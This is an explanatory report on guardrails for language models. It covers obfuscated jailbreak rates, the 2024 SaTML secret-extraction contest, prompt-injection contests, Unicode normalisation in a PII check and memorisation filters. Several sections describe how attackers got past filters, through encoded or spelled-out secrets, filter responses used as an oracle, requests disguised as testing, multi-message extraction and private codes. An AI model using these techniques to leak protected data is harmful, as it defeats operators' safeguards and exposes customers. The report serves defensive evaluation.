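In this experiment, disguising a request made it less likely to work on the model itself. Disguise helps an attacker get past the guardrail, but it also raises the chance that the model will misinterpret the request. If a detector with a 70% evasion rate screened requests to Maddula's five models, about 7% of altered requests would result in harmful help, assuming that evading the detector and getting harmful help from the model are independent. That assumption is shaky, because heavier alterations may well make a text harder for both the detector and the model to interpret.

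### Why estimates of success differ

Two other studies from 2026 differ widely on how often obfuscated requests succeed against the model itself. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports a success rate of 62.3% on seven open models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports 1.3% on five open models, measured before the defence that is the paper's main subject was added.

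The two studies also differ on whether obfuscation helps. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, direct requests succeeded 7.7% of the time, and disguising them made success eight times as likely. In Coalson and Hong's study, the models gave harmful answers to about 1.9% of undisguised requests, slightly more than to disguised ones.

The choice of models explains little of this. Two models appear in both studies, and four of Niloy and Rahaman's appear in Maddula's:

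| Model | Niloy and Rahaman | Coalson and Hong | Maddula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 3.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | – | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | – | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | – | 43% |

Mistral 7B is an exception. It complied with 91% of Maddula's plain requests, so a disguise had little safety training to get around. Without Mistral 7B, the harmful share of Maddula's altered requests falls from 9.9% to 1.5%, very close to Coalson and Hong's figure. Niloy and Rahaman's results are high for every model in the table.

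Most of the gap seems to come from scoring. Niloy and Rahaman had a language model label each reply, and they counted both "harmful" and "partial" replies as successes. A "partial" reply contains some harmful content but has heavy caveats or lacks details. Only 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated requests were labeled "harmful". If only those replies count as successes, the two studies are about six percentage points apart instead of 61.

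There are other reasons to doubt the larger number. The judging model received only the first 500 characters of each reply. If a reply began by decoding and repeating the request, the judge may have mistaken the user's words for harmful content from the model. The judge was also one of the seven models under test, so it graded its own replies. Niloy and Rahaman chose the rule for counting successes after they had the judge's results. They call the headline figure provisional and mention that a first check by a non-expert found much less harm.

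The backup method searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted most replies without one as successes. The phrases contained straight apostrophes, but some models write curly ones. As a result, at least 80 of the 472 "successes" were refusals that the search had missed. The method also counted many confused replies as successes, because an irrelevant reply is not a refusal.

Coalson and Hong used 200 requests from two standard collections and a judge that other researchers had already compared with human ratings. Niloy and Rahaman used 50 obfuscated prompts of their own, with a wider mix of disguises. The different prompts and the presence of Mistral 7B could explain the remaining gap between 7.1% and 1.3%.

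Other work suggests that lenient scoring is a common problem. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested models with harmful requests written in a different script. A second judge then checked the 548 replies that had stayed on the harmful topic for anything specific and usable. Counting every on-topic reply as harmful would have overstated the real harm nearly fivefold. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that their yes-or-no jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless, undisguised requests.

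An operator should not read the low estimate of 1.3% as an upper limit, because it covers only three particular disguises. In the same paper, Coalson and Hong used the same requests and the same judge to test another attack that relies on disguise. It succeeded between 10% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate was for Gemma 2 9B, which gave harmful answers to only 0.5% of the simpler disguised requests.

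A low attack success rate also does not prove that a model understands what it is refusing. Zhang and colleagues sent four open models harmful and harmless requests written in altered characters. All four refused at least 91% of the harmful requests, but Llama 3.1 8B also refused 99% of the harmless ones, up from 10% in plain text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B did much better, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama would have ranked slightly ahead of Qwen in a test that used only harmful requests.

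Protect AI v2 made the same mistake with Akhi's harmless prompts, and Zhang and colleagues traced part of it to a similar source. They put their altered requests in a template that told the model about the encoding, and tested unaltered text in the same template to separate its effect from that of the altered characters. They attributed the reduced ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to the template on two of the four models, and to the altered characters on a third.

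Understanding does not guarantee refusal either. One of the models in *Recoverable but Unused* could identify the meaning of 78.5% of the harmful requests in the unfamiliar script, yet it refused only 4% of them, compared with 94% of the same requests in standard Arabic. Safety training apparently taught the model to refuse requests written in certain ways, but this did not fully extend to the same requests written differently.

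All of these models are small by current standards, and more capable ones should misunderstand less. That could lead to more harm if refusal doesn't improve at the same pace. Maddula's results are slightly encouraging. Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five, misunderstood only about 3% of the altered requests and handled 93% of all requests safely.

It is also unclear how far any of these success rates apply to prompt injection. The studies tested requests for dangerous help, which models are safety-trained to refuse. An attacker might use an injection in a shop's support bot to request a customer's address, which can resemble an ordinary support task. Often the model's only reason to refuse is an instruction from the shop, which the attacker tells it to disregard. Once past the detector, the 476 injections in Hackett and colleagues' test could therefore succeed more often than the requests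 in these studies.

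## The 2024 competition to protect a secret with filters

In early 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning run by the engineering association IEEE, held a contest in which teams hid a secret of six random letters and digits in a chatbot's instructions and built defences around it. Other teams then tried to extract the secret. The setup was much like the shop's support bot, in that the operator's instructions were almost the only reason for the model to refuse. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) organised the contest and describe the results in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*.

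The secret should have been easy to protect, because the defenders could give their filters the exact six characters to look for. A filter for personal data, by contrast, has to recognise names and numbers that nobody has listed in advance.

### Three layers and a test of usefulness

A defence could have up to three layers. The first was the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It contained the secret and anything the team added about protecting it. The second was a Python filter, a short program that received the model's reply, the secret and the conversation so far, and could change or replace the reply. The third was a language-model filter, which did a similar job using a written prompt instead of code. Teams could run the two filters in either order or leave them out. Both were output rails, so nothing stopped an attacker's message from reaching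 the model.

The organisers limited each layer to 512 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, so teams had to choose which disguises to cover. A company has no such limit, and a patient developer could probably build a better defence with the same tools.

A bot that refuses everything will keep any secret, so the organisers also tested whether each defended bot was still useful. They gave it questions from two collections of exam-style problems, held ordinary conversations with it, and set a lenient pass mark. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 of them.

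The attackers could not see the prompts or filters. They could practise on every defence as often as they liked, with a different secret. In the scored stage, each extra conversation with a defence reduced their score, and they had ten guesses at its secret.

### Four per cent of conversations, every defence

The organisers recorded 137,063 conversations, of which 5,461, or 4%, extracted a secret. Yet all 44 defences fell at least once. The two results are compatible because they count different things:

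| What is counted | Total | With at least one secret extracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4% |
| Pairings of one attacking team with one defence | 1,186 | 610 | 51% |
| Attacking teams | 65 | 35 | 54% |
| Defences | 44 | 44 | 100% |

If every conversation had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* conversations would be

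1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Teams succeeded in only 51% of team-defence pairings, although they held an average of 116 conversations in each. With *p* at 4%, independent conversations would give a team an even chance of success after 17 and a 99% chance after 116, so the conversations were far from independent. Some defences were harder than others. Teams also gain little by repeating a failed approach, and only 30% of the opening messages were distinct. Teams that had broken a defence tended to break it again, about nine times on average.

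For an operator, the 4% mostly describes what the logs would look like during an attack, with a long run of failures and a few successes. It does not measure the chance that the defence will hold. The 100% means that at least one of several dozen motivated teams broke each defence, not that anyone could. In nearly half of the pairings, the attackers never got the secret.

Which figure matters more depends on what a successful attack exposes. If the secret is a password for the whole system, repeated leaks do no more harm than the first. The success rate also matters when each leak exposes one customer's address, and limiting the number of attempts then reduces the harm.

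In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) use data from a password-guarding game run by the security company Lakera and suggest two measures for evaluating defences. The first is the share of attackers who fail throughout a session, however many messages they send. The second is the share of ordinary users who get through a session without being blocked. They also recommend defences that take account of earlier messages in the session, since someone who has just set off the filter several times is more likely to be an attacker.

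### What the winners built

The organisers ranked defences by how few teams broke them. The three winning teams, Hestia, RSLLM and WreckTheLine, all put decoy secrets of the same length as the real one in the system prompt, with instructions to reveal the decoys instead. An attacker who extracted a string then had to work out whether it was genuine. Hestia expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt, so it labelled one of the decoys as the first.

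Decoys barely affected ordinary users in the contest, because those users never asked for the secret. They would do more harm in a shop, where a customer who asks for her own delivery address needs the real one. Decoys also become less effective over time. Those in the contest never changed, so attackers learned to recognise them and told the model to ignore them.

All three teams also wrote Python filters that looked for more than an exact copy of the secret. Hestia's searched the reply piece by piece for anything close to the secret or a decoy, allowing for different capitals, added punctuation or a missing character. RSLLM's looked for replies that spelled the secret out letter by letter, and WreckTheLine's looked for several standard encodings. These filters rarely blocked harmless replies, because there are about 57 billion possible six-character strings and ordinary text is very unlikely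 to contain the right one by accident. A filter for the last four digits of a social security number would probably block harmless replies more often, because there are only 10,000 possible combinations.

RSLLM's system prompt also included instructions to refuse requests for translation, role play and unusual formats. These instructions probably reduced the model's usefulness more than the filter did, since many people use chatbots to translate.

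Hestia and RSLLM also changed the capitalisation of every reply. The secret was case-sensitive, so a reply entirely in capitals lost part of it. An attacker who knew all six characters, five of them letters, but not which letters were capitals would have 32 possible versions to choose from and only ten guesses. The language-model filter then restored normal capitals to make the reply easier to read, but it couldn't restore the secret's capitals because the secret was a random string.

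This step had the clearest drawbacks. RSLLM found that Llama 2, one of the two models in the contest, could not restore the capitals reliably, so its defence for that model gave all replies in lower case. The organisers also took three defences offline for about a day, including Hestia's and RSLLM's for Llama 2, because they produced replies entirely in capitals, which broke the usefulness rules. The organisers had mistakenly told some teams this was allowed, as they admitted in SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024). Most people can read a reply without proper capitals, but code and many web addresses stop working. Restoring the capitals also takes a second model call for every reply, including those to honest users.

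Even a perfect version of this defence would do little to protect personal data, because digits have no capitals and a name can still be recognised in lowercase.

None of the winners relied much on a language model to catch leaks. WreckTheLine had no language-model filter. Hestia used its filter only to handle capital letters, because it made unwanted edits on more complicated tasks. RSLLM's filter could also block suspicious replies, but the team considered it easy to get around.

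### How the secrets got out

The successful attackers asked for the secret in forms that the filters were not designed to catch. The best of them first worked out how a filter behaved. If a filter changed a reply only when the reply contained the real secret, an attacker could use this to confirm a guess without using up one of the ten allowed. Hestia's filter also reacted to decoys, which would have made this signal less useful. Hestia and WreckTheLine also won prizes for their attacks. Many participants assumed, usually correctly, that other teams had built defences like their own.

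Contestants could defend Llama 2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Surprisingly, six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, which was worse at following instructions. Hestia's explanation was that GPT-3.5 was harder to get the secret out of, but once it revealed the secret, it could follow complicated instructions for disguising it. Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily but made only slight changes to it, which the filters caught. This fits Robust Intelligence's prediction that simple output filters would do worse as models improved, although two models are limited evidence.

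Longer conversations also helped the attackers. The published figures imply that about 3% of conversations with a single attacker message succeeded, about 9% with three messages, and about 11% with four to seven. Above seven, the rate fell to about 5%. Part of the rise may come from attackers continuing when they were already making progress. But Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that tests with only one message are inadequate, because each message can look harmless when the conversation as a whole is not. Similarly, a filter that examines one reply at a time can miss a secret that comes out in pieces. WreckTheLine suggested afterwards that future filters should look for the pieces across several replies.

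Maloyan (2026), who had won a prize in the contest's attack track, sorted the successful bypasses into four classes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. Three of the classes depend on unusual ways of writing the request or the secret, and Maloyan proposes normalisation to counter them. In the fourth, the attacker presents the request as part of a legitimate task, such as testing. Because this request uses ordinary words, there is nothing to normalise, so Maloyan proposes isolating the system instructions, along with the secret, from what the user writes.

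The thesis gives no success rate for normalisation alone, so its claim about the three classes rests more on argument than on measurement. Much of the disguised text was also in the replies, so an operator would have to normalise those as well as the incoming messages. Isolation is harder still, because a language model has no strict internal boundary between its instructions and the user's text, and the contest rules prohibited the surest form of isolation, which is to leave the secret out of the prompt.

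Maloyan tested the three layers together on the contest data. The layers cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, a large reduction for a few hundred characters of text and code, but no combination of filters stopped all four classes of attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues list adaptive attackers first among their lessons. "Adaptive" has two meanings in this field, as *PIPETTE* (2026) points out. Machine-learning researchers usually mean an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security specialists mean one who refines the attack after each response. The contest's attackers began by trial and error, and the most successful eventually learned how the defence worked too.

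A defence that blocks a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. Two defences that reworded the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would break one.

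A short test can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the attacker adapts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker send ten messages per round, learning from the replies. One defence, which stated its security rules at the start and end of the prompt, leaked only fragments in the first 25 rounds but leaked nearly everything in round 277.

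In the same study, Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks against a simple output filter. This seems to contradict the contest, but the scoring probably explains the difference. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program looked for the same kind of exact match, so a disguised secret could pass the filter and still count as no leak. The team acknowledges this weakness. In the SaTML contest, an attacker proved success by submitting the secret, so it didn't matter how the model had written it. Most of Deep's team also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

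### Newer models and later contests

Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and later contests have used stronger defences. The closest successor, at SaTML 2025, involved an AI email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. In one level of the contest, that message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email.

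Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase succeeded from start to finish. Because teams made many attempts at the same problem, Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. On the profit-forecast level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of teams that tried got past a trained text classifier. The share was 32% for a language model acting as judge and 17% for all the defences together. Across all levels, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the classifier and 506 times before beating the judge, though a few very persistent teams raise these averages.

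The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a five-week second phase. Nobody got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, so a contest does not always end with every defence broken. But the second phase attracted fewer submissions, and the attackers could not read the assistant's replies, whereas the SaTML 2024 secrets leaked through the models' replies.

A contest reported in March 2026 tested 13 more recent models, this time without a competition to build filters around them. Participants planted instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code, and tried to make AI agents carry them out without telling the user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that, as in the 2024 competition, the share of targets broken was much larger than the share of attempts that succeeded. Only 0.5% of attempts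 succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but they broke 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and they broke all 37. Participants knew more about each target than a real attacker normally would.

Newer models still cannot reliably protect a secret on their own. Deep and colleagues ran their automated attacker against GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the models' normal safety settings and no added defence. All three revealed every secret in the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini took ten rounds to reveal everything, while Claude took 300 to reach its worst leak. They recommend moving sensitive operations into separate services that the model can call, so that the model never receives the password.

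## OpenAI's check for personal data: normalising and decoding text first

OpenAI Guardrails, a library of ready-made checks that developers can add to their applications, includes a check for personal data called Contains PII. Since a revision in November 2025, this check has normalised text before searching it, which is what Maloyan proposed to counter most of the contest's disguises. Developers can also have it decode some common encodings.

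OpenAI's *Contains PII* check for Python relies on Presidio, the Microsoft tool that NeMo Guardrails also uses. The TypeScript version has its own regular expressions. Both versions can look for phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers, social security numbers and similar items.

The TypeScript edition no longer looks for people's names unless a developer switches that on, so by default it misses them even after normalising the text. OpenAI dropped the pattern for names from the defaults in version 0.2.0 because it matched any two capitalised words, including false positives such as "New York" and "European Union". The company suggests using a trained detector or a language model to find names instead.

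By default, the check replaces any match with a placeholder. This masking doesn't work on the model's replies, so OpenAI tells developers to switch to blocking there, and a single match then stops the whole reply. False positives are therefore worse on output, where the customer gets no answer, than on input, where they hide only a few characters.

### From typed text to a match

Unicode defines four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD deal only with different encodings of the same character, like the two versions of "é". NFC prefers a single code point where one exists, and NFD splits the letter from its accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace characters that Unicode regards as variants of a more basic one, such as ornamental letters or digits of unusual width. The K stands for compatibility. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating transcription software, gives these examples:

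| Character | NFD | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Å (U+00C5) | A and a ring (U+0041 U+030A) | Å (U+00C5) | Å (U+00C5) |
| Gothic-style T (U+1D517) | unchanged | unchanged | T (U+0054) |
| Old long s with a dot below (U+017F U+0323) | unchanged | unchanged | ṣ (U+1E63) |

OpenAI's TypeScript edition normalises text with NFKC, which converts full-width digits to ordinary ones. Suppose a customer gives the shop's bot a phone number in full-width digits, which are each as wide as a Japanese character. People often use these digits when writing Japanese, so the customer may not be hiding anything. The full-width 2 is U+FF12, while the ordinary 2 is U+0032. If the check looks for phone numbers with the pattern `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}`, it would miss this number without NFKC, because `\d` in TypeScript matches only the ordinary digits 0 to 9.

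| Stage | Text | Pattern matches? |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | Call me on ２０２-５５５-０１４３ | No |
| After NFKC | Call me on 202-555-0143 | Yes |
| After masking | Call me on `<PHONE_NUMBER>` | – |

In Python, the same pattern would have matched the number as typed, because `\d` matches digits in every script by default. Moving an unchanged pattern between the two languages can therefore cause it to miss such numbers.

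After NFKC normalisation, the TypeScript edition strips invisible, zero-width characters. One of these in the middle of a number would otherwise stop the pattern from matching it.

Neither step converts lookalike letters from different alphabets. NFKC leaves the Latin A and the Greek capital alpha unchanged because Unicode treats them as separate letters. Merging such lookalikes would garble Russian and Greek text. The Russian С looks like a Latin C but stands for the sound S, and the Greek capital that looks like a Latin H has η as its lower-case form.

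Unicode publishes separate lists of lookalike characters. *Stringalign* describes two of them, one for detecting security problems and one of characters that often look identical in typefaces with a harmonised design. Under Unicode Technical Standard 39, a program uses the security list to replace each character with an agreed representative of its lookalike group. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton can be mistaken for each other.

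However, a personal-data check can't simply search the skeleton, because the list also groups digits with letters. A 1 becomes a lower-case L and a 0 becomes a capital O, so a pattern for phone numbers would miss every number containing either digit. A defender needs a shorter table that maps letters from other alphabets to Latin ones and leaves digits unchanged. OpenAI's documentation mentions no such table for either edition, so an operator worried about disguised email addresses should test whether the check catches them and may have to add one.

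### Decoding, and why it is off by default

Decoding is still optional, and the current documentation for both editions lists it as off by default. When a developer turns it on, the TypeScript edition looks for text in Base64, URL encoding or hexadecimal, decodes it, and searches the result with the same patterns. If it finds personal data, it masks the encoded text in the original message. The placeholder records that the item was encoded, which helps anyone who later reads the logs.

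The contest teams could work out in advance how their secret would look in each encoding, but a check for personal data has to decode any text that might be encoded, including some that isn't. For example, an order number or tracking code may consist entirely of characters that an encoding uses, and decoding it produces meaningless bytes.

Meaningless bytes rarely look like a formatted number, though. If all 256 byte values are equally likely, the chance that eleven decoded bytes match the social security pattern from NVIDIA's documentation (nine digits and two hyphens) is

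(10/256)⁹ × (1/256)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸

Strict patterns will practically never produce false matches of this kind. Loose patterns are more likely to, especially on text that really was encoded. For example, URL encoding replaces the spaces in a web address, so a link to a page about New York would decode to two capitalised words, which the old TypeScript pattern for names would report as a person.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it leaves decoding off. One plausible reason is that ordinary links can contain encoded personal data. The shop's bot might send a customer a link to her own order with her email address encoded in it. With decoding on, the output check would block the whole reply. If she pasted the same link into a message, the input check would break the link by masking part of it. Both checks would have correctly detected her email address, and some operators would want this behaviour, but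 a developer who hadn't asked for it might well think it was a bug.

### How much normalising helps

OpenAI's documentation doesn't report how much normalisation improves detection. For a pattern-based check, normalisation tends to undo a given disguise completely or not at all. The full-width phone number, for example, matches the pattern only after normalisation. An overall percentage would therefore mostly reflect which disguises the tester chose. The published measurements come from trained detectors for other kinds of text.

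*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) has the clearest test of lookalike mapping, using a detector for AI-written text. Replacing a fifth of the characters with lookalikes got 41% of machine-written samples past the detector. Normalising the text with NFKC left that figure unchanged, while mapping characters with a table of common lookalikes reduced it to 2%.

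The 2% figure may make the defence look better than it is. At the same threshold, the detector also labelled 76% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written, and a detector that applies that label so readily will miss little machine-written text once it can read it. Creanga and Dinu also tested only one detector, and only on English. The finding that NFKC fails is safer to generalise, because the failure follows from how Unicode defines NFKC.

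Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found a similar result on material closer to a guardrail's usual work. They trained a small Polish safety classifier to label text as hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm, then altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many labels changed. Lookalike characters changed 5.5% of the labels, but none changed after a cleaning step mapped the characters back. Across all six alterations, cleaning reduced the average share of changed labels from 8.7% to 3.0%.

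Górski and colleagues point out that the cleaning step reverses alterations they made themselves, and that the classifier had seen three of the six in training. They therefore claim only that the defence works against alterations they can generate, and make no claim about an adaptive attacker. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether cleaning causes false positives.

The cleaner turns digits that stand in for letters back into letters, but it leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone to avoid corrupting real numbers. A personal-data check looks mostly for those items, so a company that reused this cleaner for its check would leave the data it wanted to protect uncleaned.

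### Cleaning the training data

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested whether to normalise a detector's training data as well as the text it checks. They trained another detector for AI-written text on either raw or normalised text, then ran each version with and without normalisation. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each arrangement caught with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

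| Training text | Not normalised in use | Normalised in use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Normalising text in use improved the results in both rows, but normalising the training text made them worse in both columns. RAID, one of the training collections, contains many copies of the same articles, disguised in different ways. Normalisation turned these copies back into the originals, and the usual step of deleting duplicates then removed them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 35.4% were lost this way. The remaining training text contained no lookalike or invisible characters, so the detector did badly when they appeared in use.

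Comparisons across a row are more reliable than those down a column, because both figures in a row come from the same trained model, while those in a column come from two separate training runs. Mady and colleagues found that repeat runs of a single configuration could differ by more than ten points. The drop from 96.6% to 94.5% could be chance, but the drop from 93.8% to 79.5% is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the same pattern appeared when they repeated the comparison with a more complex version of the detector.

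Normalisation helped almost entirely with lookalike characters and invisible spaces, two of the twelve kinds of alteration in the benchmark. A detector trained on raw text caught between 74% and 86% of these without normalisation and 97% with it, the same as for unaltered text. On collections without such characters, normalising text when running the detector changed nothing.

In Akhi's experiment, by contrast, disguised training examples made a detector block nearly anything disguised. The results probably differ because the disguised examples Akhi added were all attacks, while RAID disguises both human and machine-written articles, so a detector trained on it can't classify text by whether it is disguised. For an operator who trains a detector, this suggests keeping disguised examples of both classes in the training data and normalising only the text the detector reads in use.

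### Characters that people need

Some of the characters that a cleaner removes have a purpose. Persian writers use an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep a prefix apart from its verb without leaving a space. If a program deletes it, the letters run together and the word is misspelled. Several Indic scripts use joiners to control how consonants combine. Many emoji also need joiners. The emoji for a woman who works in technology is a woman and a laptop linked by a joiner, and without it the two appear separately.

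The cleaner in Mady and colleagues' study removes all invisible formatting characters, accents and other combining marks. This does little harm to English text, but some Hindi vowels are combining marks, so Hindi text would lose part of its spelling. Mady and colleagues tested only English text and leave other scripts as an open question. NFKC can also change what a text means. It turns the raised 9 in 10⁹ into an ordinary digit, so a billion becomes 109.

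Most of this damage is avoidable if the program searches a cleaned copy and leaves the customer's own text alone. But it is then harder to find the right place in the original, because cleaning changes the length of a text. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode, a full-width digit takes three bytes and an ordinary digit takes one. The phone number in the example takes 32 bytes as typed and 12 after NFKC. If a program found the number in the cleaned copy and masked the same 12 byte positions in the original, it would hide the first three digits, a hyphen and two of the fourth digit's three bytes, and leave the last six digits visible.

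*gaze-pii 0.7.1*, a small software library for replacing personal data with pseudonyms, avoids this by recording where the original character starts and ends for each byte of the cleaned copy. It removes joiners only from the copy, so a Persian message can go on to the model with its spelling intact and only the phone number masked.

Normalisation also removes evidence of obfuscation, because a number with invisible characters between its digits is more suspicious than the same number typed normally, and the two look identical afterwards. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the raw and normalised text side by side, raising an alert when normalisation has removed control or formatting characters, and logging what it dropped or replaced. An alert for every joiner would keep flagging ordinary Persian text. A narrower rule would probably work better, since a joiner between two Persian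 letters is normal spelling, while a joiner between two digits has almost no legitimate use.

Normalisation adds little delay because it is a single pass through the text with fixed rules. Mady and colleagues call the overhead negligible. Decoding takes longer because the program has to find text that may be encoded, decode it and search again. The second search is fast with regular expressions, but it is probably slower in the Python edition if Presidio has to run its language-processing model on the decoded text as well. OpenAI gives no timings for either edition.

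### Codes that nobody has listed

A decoder or a table of lookalike characters handles only the cases its developer thought of. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested one set of cleaning rules against attacks on a small decision-making model. The rules cut the success of the attacks they were built from by 72%, but cut that of unfamiliar attack sentences by only 27%.

Developers can add decoders as new notations turn up, but users can also invent a code while talking to a chatbot. If a user describes the code in a sentence or two, a capable model will write its answer in that code, which no existing decoder covers.

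Trying every possible code doesn't work either. Under some codes that replace digits with letters, "crocodile" stands for a nine-digit number, so the check would have to treat it, and every other nine-letter word, as a possible social security number. The check can tell an ordinary word from a leaked number only if it has the code that the user and the model agreed on. Researchers have proved a more general version of this limit.

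A trained detector doesn't depend on a list in the same way. OpenAI released one for personal data, Privacy Filter, in April 2026, but does not present it as part of the Contains PII check. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports testing it on 247 texts in which some characters were replaced with similar-looking symbols or emoji. Privacy Filter found about 91% of the personal data, and about 82% of what it flagged was personal data. There is no score for the unaltered texts, so it's unclear how much of the 9% it missed was due to the replacements.

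OpenAI warns that the detector may redact harmless strings that look random, such as hashes (short codes that programs compute from files) and sample passwords.

Another experiment in the model card is closer to the problem of a private code. In the test conversations, a word was first defined to mean, say, an electricity account number, and the number itself appeared much later, next to that word. To recognise the number as personal data, Privacy Filter had to connect it with the earlier definition. It found fewer of these numbers the further back the definition was.

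OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that the training data had too few examples of this kind. The detector's design may also contribute. It processes text in eight layers, and in each one a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side of it. If that limit holds in every layer, information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens, and better training data would not help the detector use an announcement further back than that. The numbers in this experiment were in plain digits. If they were in a private code, the detector would have to find the announcement and then use it to decode them, whereas the model that wrote the reply could have had the whole conversation to work from.

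## Filters that block verbatim copies of training text

The employee numbers in the 2023 NeMo test came from a table that the bot looked up while it was running. A model can also reproduce passages that it memorised in training, usually when the prompt contains the words that came before them. Models memorise only part of their training data, mostly passages that appear in it many times. Such a passage could be a chapter of a novel, a software licence or somebody's contact details.

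An obvious defence is to stop the model from copying its training data verbatim. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this almost perfectly, but found that memorised text still came out.

### Checking every token

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Before the choice, the filter, called MemFree, adds a candidate token to the last nine tokens and looks up the resulting sequence in a list drawn from the training data. If the sequence is on the list, MemFree sets the candidate's probability to zero, so the model can never complete that sequence and uses another token. The user gets a normal reply instead of a refusal.

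The training data was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The program has to check the list for every token, so the lookup must be fast. Ippolito and colleagues stored the list in a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records which items belong to a set without keeping the items themselves.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts the sequence into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. MemFree uses seven hash functions. To look up a sequence, the program calculates its seven positions and reads the bits there. If any of them is 0, the sequence is not in the filter, because adding it would have set all seven to 1. If all seven are 1, the filter reports a match.

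Bits never return to 0, so a stored sequence always produces a match. But other sequences may between them have set the same seven bits, and the filter then reports a sequence that is not in the set. In a filter of the right size, about half the bits are 1, so the chance of this is roughly (1/2)⁷, or just under 1%. The number of bits needed for *N* sequences at a false positive rate of *p* is

−*N* ln *p* / (ln 2)²

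At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per sequence, regardless of length. Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by storing only sequences that appear at least ten times in the Pile, since the model is most likely to memorise those. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for a filter storing all ten-token sequences. Checking 10,000 sequences took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

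If false positives are independent, a 50-token reply has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Each one replaces a token with a likely alternative, which rarely matters in ordinary prose but would make an order number wrong.

### Copies with a few words changed

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They had the models continue passages from the Pile, many of which appear there dozens of times. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 continuations exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not on the filter's list.

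Many of the other continuations were still recognisable. Text passes a rule against ten-token matches if one token in ten is different, so a 50-token copy can pass with five changes and 90% of its tokens intact. Most replies needed fewer than five changes. Often the new token was a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" for "and", much like the alterations people use to get past a filter. The model made these changes without being asked, because the filter had ruled out the exact token and the next most likely one was often a variant of it.

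Ippolito and colleagues measured near-copying with BLEU, a score from translation research that compares runs of one to four words in two texts. A score of 1 means the texts are identical. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the original. A song lyric with a few altered words, for example, scored 0.79. By this measure, models without the filter had memorised up to twice as many passages as an exact comparison found. With the filter on, the average score stayed at about 0.6 for models of every size, so MemFree made the copies less faithful. Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by reading examples, and they warn that it may count too many cases or too few.

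They also found that the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, let through memorised code that differed from the original only in style or minor details.

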